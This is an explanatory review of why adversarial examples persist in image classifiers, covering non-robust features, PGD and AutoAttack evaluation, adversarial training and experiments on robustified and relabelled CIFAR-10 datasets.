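# Why adversarial examples persist after non-robust features are removed from training

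## Adversarial examples and the two kinds of feature

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-studied cases are photographs. A neural network that correctly labels a picture of a pig may label it an airliner after someone adds faint noise computed to mislead it, although a person sees no difference between the two versions. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in deep networks in 2013, and thousands of papers on it soon followed.

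Researchers still dispute why such images exist. The most influential answer, from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traces the weakness to the training images. They argue that photographs contain patterns that predict the right label well, that people do not notice, and that a tiny change can reverse. They call these patterns non-robust features. The claim's precise mathematical form depends on how a network gets from pixels to a label and on what an attacker may do to the pixels.

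### From pixels to a label, and back

A neural network classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes (ships, frogs, dogs and so on), has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Researchers usually rescale these numbers from the range 0–255 to 0–1. The network puts them through many layers of arithmetic, with millions of adjustable weights, and outputs one score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction.

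Training needs a measure of how wrong the scores are, known as the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy. For an image of class y and scores z₁ to z_K it is

loss = −z_y + log(e^z₁ + … + e^z_K)

which is close to zero when the correct class is far ahead and grows as it falls behind. Calculus gives the gradient of the loss, that is, how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Standard training moves all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, over and over, on unaltered images.

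An attacker can use the same calculus on the other set of numbers. The weights now stay fixed, and the attacker computes the gradient with respect to the pixels. For each of the 3,072 values it shows whether raising or lowering that value would make the network more wrong. The most widely used method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as a near-universal attack among those that work from gradients. It goes like this:

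1. Start from the original image, or from a random point very near it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values.
3. Move every value a small step in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. If the image has strayed further from the original than the rules allow, pull it back to the limit, then return to step 2.

In symbols, with x for the image, θ for the weights, α for the step size and Π for the pulling-back in step 4:

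x_next = Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y)) )

Any one of these nudges does almost nothing. The attack works because thousands of them push the loss the same way at once.

### Budgets and robust accuracy

Without a limit, the attacker could swap the pig for a photograph of an airliner. Every test therefore fixes a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make under a stated norm (a way of measuring size). The two most common norms are ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 steps on the 0–255 scale. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value.

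A limit on each value and a limit on Euclidean length restrict the attacker differently. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual Euclidean limit of 0.5. But an attacker who uses the whole 0.5 on one value can move it by half its range, which the 8/255 limit forbids. The conventional limits are those of *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard. It uses 8/255 or Euclidean 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The 8/255 limit on CIFAR-10 is by far the most common. *VanillaBench* (2026), which drew on the leaderboard, found 98 CIFAR-10 networks under that limit and 20 under the Euclidean one.

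Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Croce and colleagues point out that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so no known method does it efficiently for networks of useful size. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images the network still classifies correctly. Every misclassification the attack finds is a real failure, but the attack can miss others. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and stronger attacks can only lower it.

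Plain PGD can greatly overestimate robustness. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identified two causes. The first is PGD's fixed step size. The second is that when the correct class scores far above the others, the cross-entropy gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving the attack no direction to follow. They took a published CIFAR-10 defence with this second problem and divided all its class scores by a constant, which left its predictions unchanged but made PGD much more effective against it.

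Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that doesn't change when the network's outputs are rescaled. Another searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and the last uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. Across more than 50 networks from 35 papers, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 networks the drop was more than 10%.

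AutoAttack is still RobustBench's standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), but it is no longer the strongest test available. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built attack suites that matched or beat it on most of the networks they held back for testing. Under the ℓ∞ norm, AutoAttack scored above 98 on every network, on an index where 100 means as good as all the known attacks in their pool combined, so there was little room for improvement. An AutoAttack figure at 8/255 is therefore probably a fairly tight upper bound, at least relative to known attacks. Scionis and colleagues also found that rankings depend on the budget, since one network can lead at a small ε and trail at a larger one.

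A lower bound on robust accuracy requires proof. Verification software can sometimes prove that no change within the budget alters the label of a given image. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports 36.46% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 35.60% by proof for one CIFAR-10 network trained with such proofs in mind. The true figure lies between the two, and a gap of less than a percentage point is unusual. For a more conventional robust network in the same paper, AutoAttack gave 41.99%, but the verifier could not settle any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds.

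### Adversarial training

The obvious defence is to put the attacker inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the change to the image, Δ is the set of changes within the budget, and E is the average over the data. The attacker chooses δ to maximize the loss on each image, and the trainer chooses the weights to minimize the average of those maximum losses. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a new batch of images and then updates the weights on the attacked versions. PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so training can miss some harmful changes.

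Adversarial training still works, up to a point. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against PGD. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained networks on five collections of medical images and attacked them with AutoAttack at 4/255. The networks with standard training scored essentially zero, and the adversarially trained ones scored between 57% and 74%. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still describes adversarial training as the most reliable defence.

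The adversarial examples discussed so far are what Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call sensitivity-based, meaning that a small change alters the network's prediction but not the true label. Invariance-based adversarial examples are the reverse, in that the true label changes and the prediction stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and overly robust networks still classified it as a 3. Their definition excludes images that people can no longer assign to any class, but Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a related failure with such images in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*. They degraded photographs until people could hardly classify them, and the network under attack usually kept the original label.

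### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues give their definitions for two classes, such as dogs (y = +1) and cats (y = −1). A feature is any function f that takes an image and returns a number, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the whole dataset. For example, a feature could measure how furry the animal looks, or it could be a weighted sum of pixel values that people have no name for.

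A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

This holds when f tends to be high for dogs and low for cats. With the scaling above, the largest possible value is 1.

A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

Now the attacker may alter every image to weaken this feature as much as the budget allows, and the feature must still point to the right label on average. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) describes the quantity on the left as the feature's correlation with the label during an attack.

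A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any γ of zero or more. Its worst-case average is therefore negative. An attacker can reverse the signal, not just weaken it, so that images of dogs carry evidence for "cat".

In a hypothetical example, suppose ear shape differs strongly between dogs and cats, by 50 steps of pixel value either side of the average, but is misleading in one photograph in ten. Let f return +1 for dog-like ears and −1 for cat-like ears. Its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can shift the reading by 8/50 = 0.16, which lowers the usefulness to 0.64 in the worst case, so the ears are a robust feature.

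Suppose also that every dog photograph carries a texture too faint for anyone to notice, a fixed pattern that raises some pixel values by 4 steps and lowers others by 4, and that every cat photograph carries the opposite pattern. The texture predicts the label perfectly, so its usefulness is 1. But it is non-robust, because the same attacker can shift the reading by 8/4 = 2, which changes it from +1 to −1 for every dog.

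A classifier, in this framework, adds up its features with weights and reports the sign of the total:

C(x) = sign( b + Σ w_f · f(x) )

where b is a constant. Give the ears and the texture equal weight, set b to zero, and attack a dog with perfectly clear ears. The ears now contribute 0.84 and the texture −1. The total is −0.16, and the output is "cat".

A network gives weight to the texture because standard training rewards only usefulness. In the example, the texture predicts better than the ears do, and the loss includes no preference for ears. Adversarial training changes this, since a feature that the attacker can reverse raises the loss, but it also makes the network give up real information. On one of the medical collections, images of tissue, Mouton and colleagues found that accuracy on unaltered images fell from 88.55% with standard training to 76.08% with adversarial training.

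Whether a feature is robust depends on the attacker's budget. If the attacker may move each value by only 2 steps, the texture reading falls from 1 to 0.5 and the texture counts as a robust feature. The definitions are also looser than the intuition behind them. If we add to the ear reading a random pattern that is unrelated to dogs or cats but that an attacker can change greatly, the sum still correlates with the label, and the attacker can reverse it. It therefore counts as a useful, non-robust feature even though the fragile part predicts nothing. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their framework allows such mixtures and credit the observation to Goh. They reply that their experiments rule out mixtures as the explanation, because a network trained on the fragile part alone would then fail on ordinary images, and theirs did not.

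They also said that non-robust features need not be the only source of adversarial examples. Still, if these features cause the weakness, a network trained without them should not be vulnerable. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the test of this prediction by using standard training on images rebuilt to contain mainly robust features. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training on the original images.

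## What happened when networks were trained without non-robust features

When Ilyas and colleagues first ran this test in 2019, the results looked much better for their theory. Networks given standard training on the rebuilt images correctly classified about ten times as many attacked photographs as networks trained on the originals. But the attack budget was small and limited only the Euclidean length of the change. Other groups have since repeated the experiment with larger budgets and stronger attacks, and very little of the protection remains at a budget of 8/255.

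### Rebuilding the images

Nobody has a list of non-robust features to delete from a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues started with a network that adversarial training had already made robust. They treated the features this network uses as the robust ones and rebuilt every training image to keep only those.

A network's features are easiest to pin down at its penultimate layer, which outputs the last list of numbers before the class scores. Each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in this list, so anything about the image that the list leaves out cannot affect the prediction. In ResNet-50, the network they used, the list has 2,048 entries. Write g(x) for the list that image x produces. The new dataset should then meet two conditions:

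- For every feature f in g, E[ y · f(x) ] is the same on the new images as on the originals.
- For every other feature f, E[ y · f(x) ] = 0 on the new images.

The procedure for CIFAR-10 went like this:

1. Train a ResNet-50 adversarially, with a Euclidean budget of 0.5.
2. Take a training image x, say a dog, and record g(x).
3. Pick another training image at random, paying no attention to the label of the first. It might be a truck.
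4. Compute the distance between the truck's list and the dog's, and the gradient of that distance with respect to the truck's pixels.
5. Move the pixels a short way in the direction that shrinks the distance, and keep every value between 0 and 1. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until there have been 1,000 moves.
6. Label the result "dog" and go on to the next training image.

In symbols, the rebuilt image x_r is the solution of

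min over x_r of ‖ g(x_r) − g(x) ‖₂

The search works much like projected gradient descent (PGD), but it doesn't limit how much the image of the truck can change. The finished image usually looks like a dog to people too.

Starting the search from a random image removes the non-robust features. The list has fewer entries than the image has pixel values (2,048 against 3,072), so many different images produce nearly the same list, and whatever the robust network ignores can stay roughly as it was in the starting image. In the earlier example of dogs and cats, the search gives a rebuilt dog the ears of a dog because the robust network uses ears. The faint texture is left over from the starting image, which was a cat as often as a dog. Over the whole dataset, the texture therefore agrees with the label half the time and its usefulness falls from 1 to 0, so using it doesn't help a network during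 standard training.

### The 2019 result

Ilyas and colleagues then used standard training on the rebuilt images and attacked the resulting networks on the unmodified CIFAR-10 test photographs. They also built a second version of the dataset from random noise instead of photographs, using 10,000 optimization steps per image. The attack budgets in the table are Euclidean lengths.

| Training | Unaltered images | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
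|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, robustified images (from photographs) | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, robustified images (from noise) | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Standard, images rebuilt with a non-robust network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The last row is a control in which the researchers ran the same procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one, and the protection disappeared. So rebuilding images doesn't by itself make a network robust, and it matters which features the rebuilt images keep. The researchers also considered whether the new images might encode the robust network's weights. That is unlikely, because networks of other designs gave the same results when trained on the same images.

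The attacks were fairly thorough for the time. They used up to 2,500 steps of PGD, many step sizes, and a second loss function from Carlini and Wagner. Accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.25 settled at about 48% with either loss.

They concluded that the weakness is at least partly a property of the data and that standard training doesn't inevitably produce it. That inference seems right as far as it goes. The training procedure was the same in both cases, only the images differed, and the robustness changed a lot. (They supported the same view with relabelled adversarial datasets, a separate experiment.)

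Even so, the table shows a large gap at a budget of 0.5, where training on the robustified images gave 21.85% accuracy and adversarial training gave 70.90%. To investigate, Ilyas and colleagues attacked one of their networks on three sets of images at a budget of 0.25. It scored 77.33% on the rebuilt images it had learned from, 62.49% on new images rebuilt the same way from test photographs, and 48.27% on the original test photographs. So roughly half of the drop from the first set to the last is an ordinary failure to generalize to unseen images, and the rest comes from the difference between rebuilt images and real ones.

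### What "removed" means

The second condition may not hold. Ilyas and colleagues say they couldn't ensure that features outside the robust network stopped predicting the label, because they had no access to those features. They assumed that the search doesn't affect them. But the search changes pixels, and the pixels that make up an ear also carry part of the texture. If making the ears more dog-like tends to make the texture more dog-like too, the texture becomes predictive of the label again.

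The features that the filter deliberately keeps are not perfectly robust either, so a dataset built from them has the same weaknesses. The network that supplied them classified 90.83% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 70.90% under attack with a budget of 0.5. For about a fifth of the images, then, an attacker could still shift the network's features enough to change its answer.

"Removed" therefore means filtered through one robust network. Nobody has certified any dataset as free of fragile features, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since a feature can be any function of the pixels and no test can check them all. So when a network in the results below fails after training on robustified images, it might be using fragile features that the filter missed, as Crawford and colleagues believe, or robust features might not be enough for robustness, as Ang Li and colleagues suggested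 in 2023.

### The same test at larger budgets

In 2026, Crawford and colleagues rebuilt CIFAR-10 in the same way and measured robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ norm. They ran PGD for 100 steps, steering each image towards a particular wrong class.

| Training | Unaltered images | 3/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial, original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
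| Standard, robustified images | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |

At a perturbation budget of 3/255, training on the robustified images raised accuracy under attack from 3.7% to 42.2%. At the usual budget of 8/255, it made almost no difference. The control dataset, rebuilt with an ordinary network, also gave 2.0% at 8/255, so it no longer mattered at that budget whether the network used to rebuild the images was robust.

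With standard training on the original images, accuracy was 66.5% at a perturbation budget of 1/255 but collapsed at 3/255. With the robustified images, it was 9.3% at 5/255, so the new dataset seems to have delayed the collapse by about 2/255. The adversarially trained network still scored 78.8% at 5/255 and 14.2% at 16/255.

Earlier experiments had similar results. In *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement*, Wang and Horne (2020) took a ResNet-50 trained on the robustified dataset that Ilyas and colleagues had published and attacked it with ℓ∞ perturbations of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The network's protection against Euclidean attacks extended to the weaker ℓ∞ attacks but not to the one at 8/255. Training on the dataset also protected ResNet-18 and VGG-16 networks against Euclidean attacks.

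Wang and Horne hoped to use the dataset as a defence that needed little compute. They mixed robustified images with ordinary ones in every training batch, in proportions from 0 to 100%. Replacing a tenth of the ordinary images raised robust accuracy considerably. When only a tenth of the images were ordinary, accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by about four points, much less than when none were. They acknowledged that robust accuracy was still below that of the best defences.

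They also tried an attack that rotates the image by up to 30 degrees and shifts it by up to three pixels, testing 775 combinations on each photograph. A ResNet-50 trained on the original images classified 15.28% of the photographs correctly under every combination, and one trained on the robustified images 9.88%. Part of the gap comes from the second network's lower accuracy on unaltered images (84.75% against 94.84%), but it also lost a larger share of that accuracy. A small rotation changes many pixel values by far more than any of the budgets above, so this result doesn't contradict the theory, but it does show that "robust" in "robust feature" means robust to one family of changes.

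In *Not So Robust After All*, Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2023) questioned the role of the norm. They rebuilt CIFAR-10 from random noise, trained a ResNet-50 on it, and tested the network against attacks that had not been used to build the dataset. Their Euclidean results were close to those from 2019, with accuracy of 81.3% on unaltered images, 48.3% at a limit of 0.25 and 20.2% at 0.5. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.025 (about 6/255), accuracy fell to 16.8% after only five steps of PGD.

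The mismatch between attacks does not seem to explain the low robustness. The robust network used to build this dataset had trained only against Euclidean changes, yet it scored 54% under the same ℓ∞ attack. Most of that robustness did not carry over to the network trained on the dataset. Garaev and colleagues also built a second dataset from a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, which should have helped if the norm were the problem. Training on it gave a slightly worse score under attack, 15.5%, and a lower score on unaltered images, 73%.

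They concluded that attacks compromise more than non-robust features. This would follow if their dataset contained only robust features, but the filter can't guarantee that. Their suggestion that training on robustified data may be a special case of adversarial training is weaker. They based it on comparing the accuracies of the two kinds of network across attacks, where they found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.42). Finding no significant difference between two short lists of numbers is poor evidence that they are alike, and the adversarially trained network was more accurate under almost every attack.

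### Robustness that depends on the attack

Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022) reported a more discouraging result in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* They tried to build a better robustified dataset by adjusting the training images directly instead of filtering them through a robust network. They wanted any model trained on these images to withstand attack.

The obstacle is that one would normally have to train a whole network to find out whether a change to the training images had helped. They avoided this with kernel regression, a method that predicts a label for a new image by combining the training labels according to how similar the new image is to each training image. With X for the training images, Y for their labels and K for the measure of similarity, the prediction is

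f(x) = K(x, X)ᵀ K(X, X)⁻¹ Y

The formula gives the fitted model without a training loop, and calculus shows how the model's errors would change if any pixel of any training image changed. They used the neural tangent kernel for K, which describes how a network with infinitely wide layers would learn. They hoped the images would then also work for real networks.

The adv-KIP algorithm starts with a large set of CIFAR-10 images (40,000 in the main experiments) and draws a second set to stand in for test images. It fits a model to the first set and uses PGD to attack that model on the second set. It then adjusts the pixels and labels of the first set to reduce the errors on the attacked images, draws a new second set, and repeats.

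In the first tests, a small convolutional network (a standard design for images, here with three convolutional layers) was trained on the adjusted images with standard training. It scored 72.10% on unaltered photographs and 67.03% under PGD at 8/255. With adversarial training, the same design scored only 31.49% under PGD. When Tsilivis and colleagues then ran AutoAttack, accuracy fell to 0.00% for the network trained on the adjusted images and to 26.18% for the adversarially trained one.

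To test whether the problem was specific to their own method, the researchers built a robustified dataset by the 2019 recipe, using a ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and ran the same tests on four kinds of network. The small convolutional network scored 52.91% under PGD at 8/255 but 0.00% under AutoAttack. The best AutoAttack score of the four was 0.40%.

The cause was overconfidence, which makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish. Croce and Hein had already identified this weakness in plain PGD. Tsilivis and colleagues added that training images alone can cause the problem in an ordinary network with no special defence.

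Several of their measurements support this explanation. During training, the loss and the gradient shrank towards zero on test images the network classified correctly and kept growing on those it misclassified. The network was extremely confident in nearly all its predictions, right or wrong. Adversarial training produced neither pattern. They also ran the parts of AutoAttack separately on the small network trained on the robustified dataset. Accuracy was 52.18% under the version of PGD that uses cross-entropy, 0.00% under a version with a loss that doesn't flatten out, and 0.03% under the attack that uses no gradients.

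Tsilivis and colleagues wrote that their finding shattered a long-standing claim. That is hard to dispute at 8/255 but less clear at small budgets, because not every attack suffers from vanishing gradients. Crawford and colleagues aimed each attack at a chosen wrong class, using the loss for that class. The slope of this loss with respect to the class's score is −(1 − p_t), where p_t is the probability the network gives the class. The slope is therefore close to −1 when the network gives nearly all its probability to the right answer. This probably explains why Crawford and colleagues found the collapse to 2.0% with PGD alone, and it means vanishing gradients can't account for their 42.2% at 3/255. The same goes for the second loss that Ilyas and colleagues tried in 2019, which compares the correct class's score with the best wrong score and doesn't flatten out either.

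Yet the networks that Tsilivis and colleagues trained showed much less protection at small budgets when tested with AutoAttack. On the dataset published in 2019, at a Euclidean budget of 64/255 (about 0.25), the four designs kept between 7% and 26% accuracy, well short of the original 48%. The attack and the training may each explain some of the difference. Tsilivis and colleagues trained for up to 2,000 passes through the data and chose the learning rate that gave the best accuracy under PGD, a choice that may well favour overconfident networks. From these results, I think robustified images give some real protection against very small changes, but the amount depends heavily on the network and its training.

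### Later attempts to put robustness into data

Recent work on this idea mostly comes from dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a few synthetic images per class so that new networks train quickly. Training on a distilled dataset could in principle make a network robust as well as accurate. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, asked how far this works and proposed a method called C²R.

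C²R attacks images while it builds the dataset, and ranks them by their margin after the attack, that is, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

m(x) = min over δ in Δ of [ z_y(x + δ) − max over k ≠ y of z_k(x + δ) ]

A negative margin means the attack succeeded. The method works on the images with the smallest margins first. It adjusts the synthetic images so that the network's internal representation of a picture stays close to that of its attacked version and far from those of other classes.

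A small convolutional network trained on 500 synthetic images, 50 per class, instead of CIFAR-10's 50,000 reached 64.73% accuracy on unaltered photographs. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy fell to 40.67% at a perturbation budget of 1/255, 22.49% at 2/255, 8.67% at 3/255 and 3.56% at 4/255. The dataset is too small to compare these figures directly with those for full robustified datasets, but the pattern is similar, with useful protection at the smallest budgets and almost none at 4/255, half the usual budget.

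The evidence is mixed on how much of this protection comes from the effort to build robustness in. Li and colleagues report that C²R beats earlier methods by an average of 2.8 points across several datasets and attacks. But in their AutoAttack tests on CIFAR-10 with 50 images per class, it did about as well as D⁴M, a method that uses an image generator to produce representative pictures of each class and involves no attacks. D⁴M scored 21.77% at 2/255, less than a point behind C²R, and was slightly ahead at 1/255 and 3/255. With a single image per class, C²R has a clear advantage, scoring 21.20% against 7.88% at 2/255, though its accuracy on unaltered photographs is then only 35.04%.

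ROME (2025) aligns the features of clean and attacked images class by class, and GUARD (2025) penalizes sharp curvature in the loss. Li and colleagues compared D⁴M, ROME and C²R on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the best result under PGD was 4.17%.

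## The view that the weakness lies in the data

The poor results for robustified images at 8/255 are not enough to refute Ilyas and colleagues, whose case rests at least as much on a second experiment. They built training sets in which only the non-robust features, which the first experiment had removed, matched the labels. Almost every label looks wrong to a person, yet networks trained on these sets classified ordinary photographs far better than chance.

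In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain the experiment's purpose by describing two possible worlds. In one, a network is oversensitive to patterns unrelated to the classes, perhaps because it has overfitted its training images. Adversarial examples are then defects that better training methods could remove. In the other, the patterns an attacker changes do help to classify new photographs. Even a network with no defects would then be vulnerable, because standard training rewards whatever predicts the label.

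Engstrom and colleagues argue that adversarial examples come at least partly from fragile patterns in the data. They don't claim that the data is the only cause, since perhaps only some network designs can learn those patterns.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

The procedure for building a relabelled adversarial dataset from CIFAR-10 is short:

1. Train a ResNet-50 with standard training.
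2. Take a training image, say a deer, and choose a target class for it, say "dog".
3. Run projected gradient descent (PGD) for 100 steps to make the network answer "dog", keeping the Euclidean length of the change within 0.5.
4. Add the altered image to the new dataset with the label "dog", and go on to the next image.

A person still sees a deer and would call the label wrong. The researchers then trained a new network on these images in the standard way and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs.

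They chose the target classes in two ways. In the random-label dataset, each image gets a random target, so antlers appear equally often with every label and don't help predict the label. In the fixed-label dataset, the target is the next class in CIFAR-10's list, so deer are labeled "dog", dogs "frog" and frogs "horse".

The fixed labels make the test much harder. Every training image labelled "dog" is a picture of a deer with a faint perturbation, and antlers always appear with that label. A network that learned to use antlers would therefore call every deer in the test set a dog. If the network nevertheless recognizes real dogs, it must have learned to do so from the perturbation, and real dogs must contain a similar pattern.

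Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in 2026. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images. Restricted ImageNet contains larger photographs, with ImageNet's animal categories grouped into nine broad classes.

| Training images | CIFAR-10, 2019 | CIFAR-10, 2026 | Restricted ImageNet, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Relabelled, random targets | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
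| Relabelled, fixed targets | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The replication's figure for fixed labels was clearly lower, at 33.4%, but that is still more than three times chance on a dataset where everything a person can see points to the wrong answer. A good score is harder to define on Restricted ImageNet, because more than half of the categories that went into it are dog breeds.

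The network trained on fixed labels could have learned the visible content instead of the faint patterns, since both predicted its training labels. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by counting how often it gave a test photograph the next class in the list. It did so for 16.2% of photographs and gave the correct class for 43.7%, so it relied more on the faint patterns.

A control experiment used perturbations computed against an adversarially trained network, which should contain few non-robust features. A network trained on that fixed-label dataset predicted the correct class for 5.8% of photographs and the next class for 65.5%.

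The same idea may explain transfer, in which an adversarial example made for one network also fools others. Two networks trained on similar photographs will probably learn similar fragile patterns, and reversing those patterns will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-label dataset. Adversarial examples made for the original ResNet-50 most often fooled the designs that had learned most from this dataset. Conversely, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) presents adversarial examples that neither transfer nor help a new network to learn.

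### Leaks and borrowed knowledge

The random-label experiment's 63.3% accuracy is weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. If labels are assigned at random, the feature's average agreement with them is 0. The attack then moves every value 0.1 towards the assigned label, which raises the average agreement to 0.1. A network could learn what cats look like from this small correlation, without using non-robust features.

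Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much a network could gain this way. He trained a linear classifier on only ten features from a robust linear model. These features are simple enough to prove that they withstand Euclidean changes of 0.25. Trained on the random-label dataset, the classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test images. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that figure is for Restricted ImageNet; the corresponding figure for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%. The true leak may be larger, since features from a deep robust network would probably pick up more.

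With the fixed-label dataset, Goh's classifier scored 6.81%, worse than guessing. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed labels partly to deal with this problem. A robust feature with a value of −1 still has a value of −0.9 after the attack, so it still indicates the wrong class. Goh agreed that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy on this dataset. The argument therefore depends mainly on the 43.7% accuracy, or on the 33.4% from the replication.

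Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that the perturbations aren't needed. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, so it still made many mistakes, and collected the 18,768 training images it got wrong. He left the images unaltered but labeled them with the network's wrong answers. A new network trained only on these images and labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set.

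Wallace trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and had it label pictures of clothing as digits. A second network trained on those labeled pictures classified 91.04% of real digits correctly. He attributes this to distillation, in which the labels carry information about the network that produced them, so a new network partly recovers what the old one had learned.

Engstrom and colleagues accept this description but not the conclusion. Their datasets worked for networks of different designs, so they must transfer features rather than weights. If the old network's perturbations had used patterns that are useless on real photographs, the new network would have learned those patterns and failed the test. This reply seems right for the fixed-label dataset. But Wallace's experiment does show that learning from wrong labels is not, by itself, a sign of non-robust features.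 If a half-trained network labels a horse on grass a "frog", a new network trained on that label may learn to associate green backgrounds with frogs, and a green background is a robust feature.

### Ten thousand weak features

The relabelled datasets suggest that photographs contain patterns that are both predictive and fragile, but not how a pattern can be both. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, had already given a simple mathematical model of this. Take a label y that is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and an input made of 10,001 numbers:

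- x₁, the robust feature, equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise.
- Each of the other 10,000 numbers is a weak feature. It follows a normal distribution with mean 0.03 · y and variance 1.

A single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has the same mean, 0.03 · y, and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The average has the wrong sign only when it falls more than three standard deviations from its mean in the wrong direction, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. Standard training will rely on the average because it predicts far better than the robust feature.

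An attacker who can change every number by up to 0.06 can shift all the weak features against the label, moving their mean from 0.03 · y to −0.03 · y. Their average then predicts the label correctly only about 0.1% of the time, even though each shift is tiny compared with the feature's natural spread. A change of 0.06 can only move the robust feature from 1 to 0.94, which does not change its sign.

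A classifier that drops the weak features and uses only x₁ is 95% accurate, even under any attack with a budget below 1. Removing the non-robust features should therefore work in this model.

Robustness does lower accuracy somewhat, and Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid this on data with one robust feature and many weak ones. If a classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs is δ, its robust accuracy is at most 19δ, because attacked weak features look exactly like ordinary weak features from the other class. On ordinary inputs, the robust feature conflicts with the weak ones about one time in twenty, and the weak ones are nearly always right. A classifier with 99% accuracy must therefore follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of these conflicts. Under attack, the features conflict on nineteen inputs out of twenty, and the robust feature is right. The classifier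 follows it at most a fifth of the time, so its robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data when they trained linear classifiers on MNIST. Standard training gave some weight even to pixels with little connection to the label, while adversarial training gave them none. They also got a robust classifier without adversarial training by using only the pixels that correlated fairly well with the label. Adding more pixels raised accuracy but lowered robustness.

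Goh looked for fragile features in photographs of trucks and frogs from CIFAR-10. He used linear features, which are weighted sums of pixel values, because the effect of an attack on them is easy to calculate:

usefulness under attack = usefulness − ε · s

Here s is the most the feature can change per unit of budget. In the model above, a single weak feature has a usefulness of 0.03 and loses 0.06 under attack. The average of the weak features has a usefulness of 0.95 and loses 1.90. Averaging cancels the random noise in the weak features, but it can't cancel the attacker's shifts, because they all go in the same direction.

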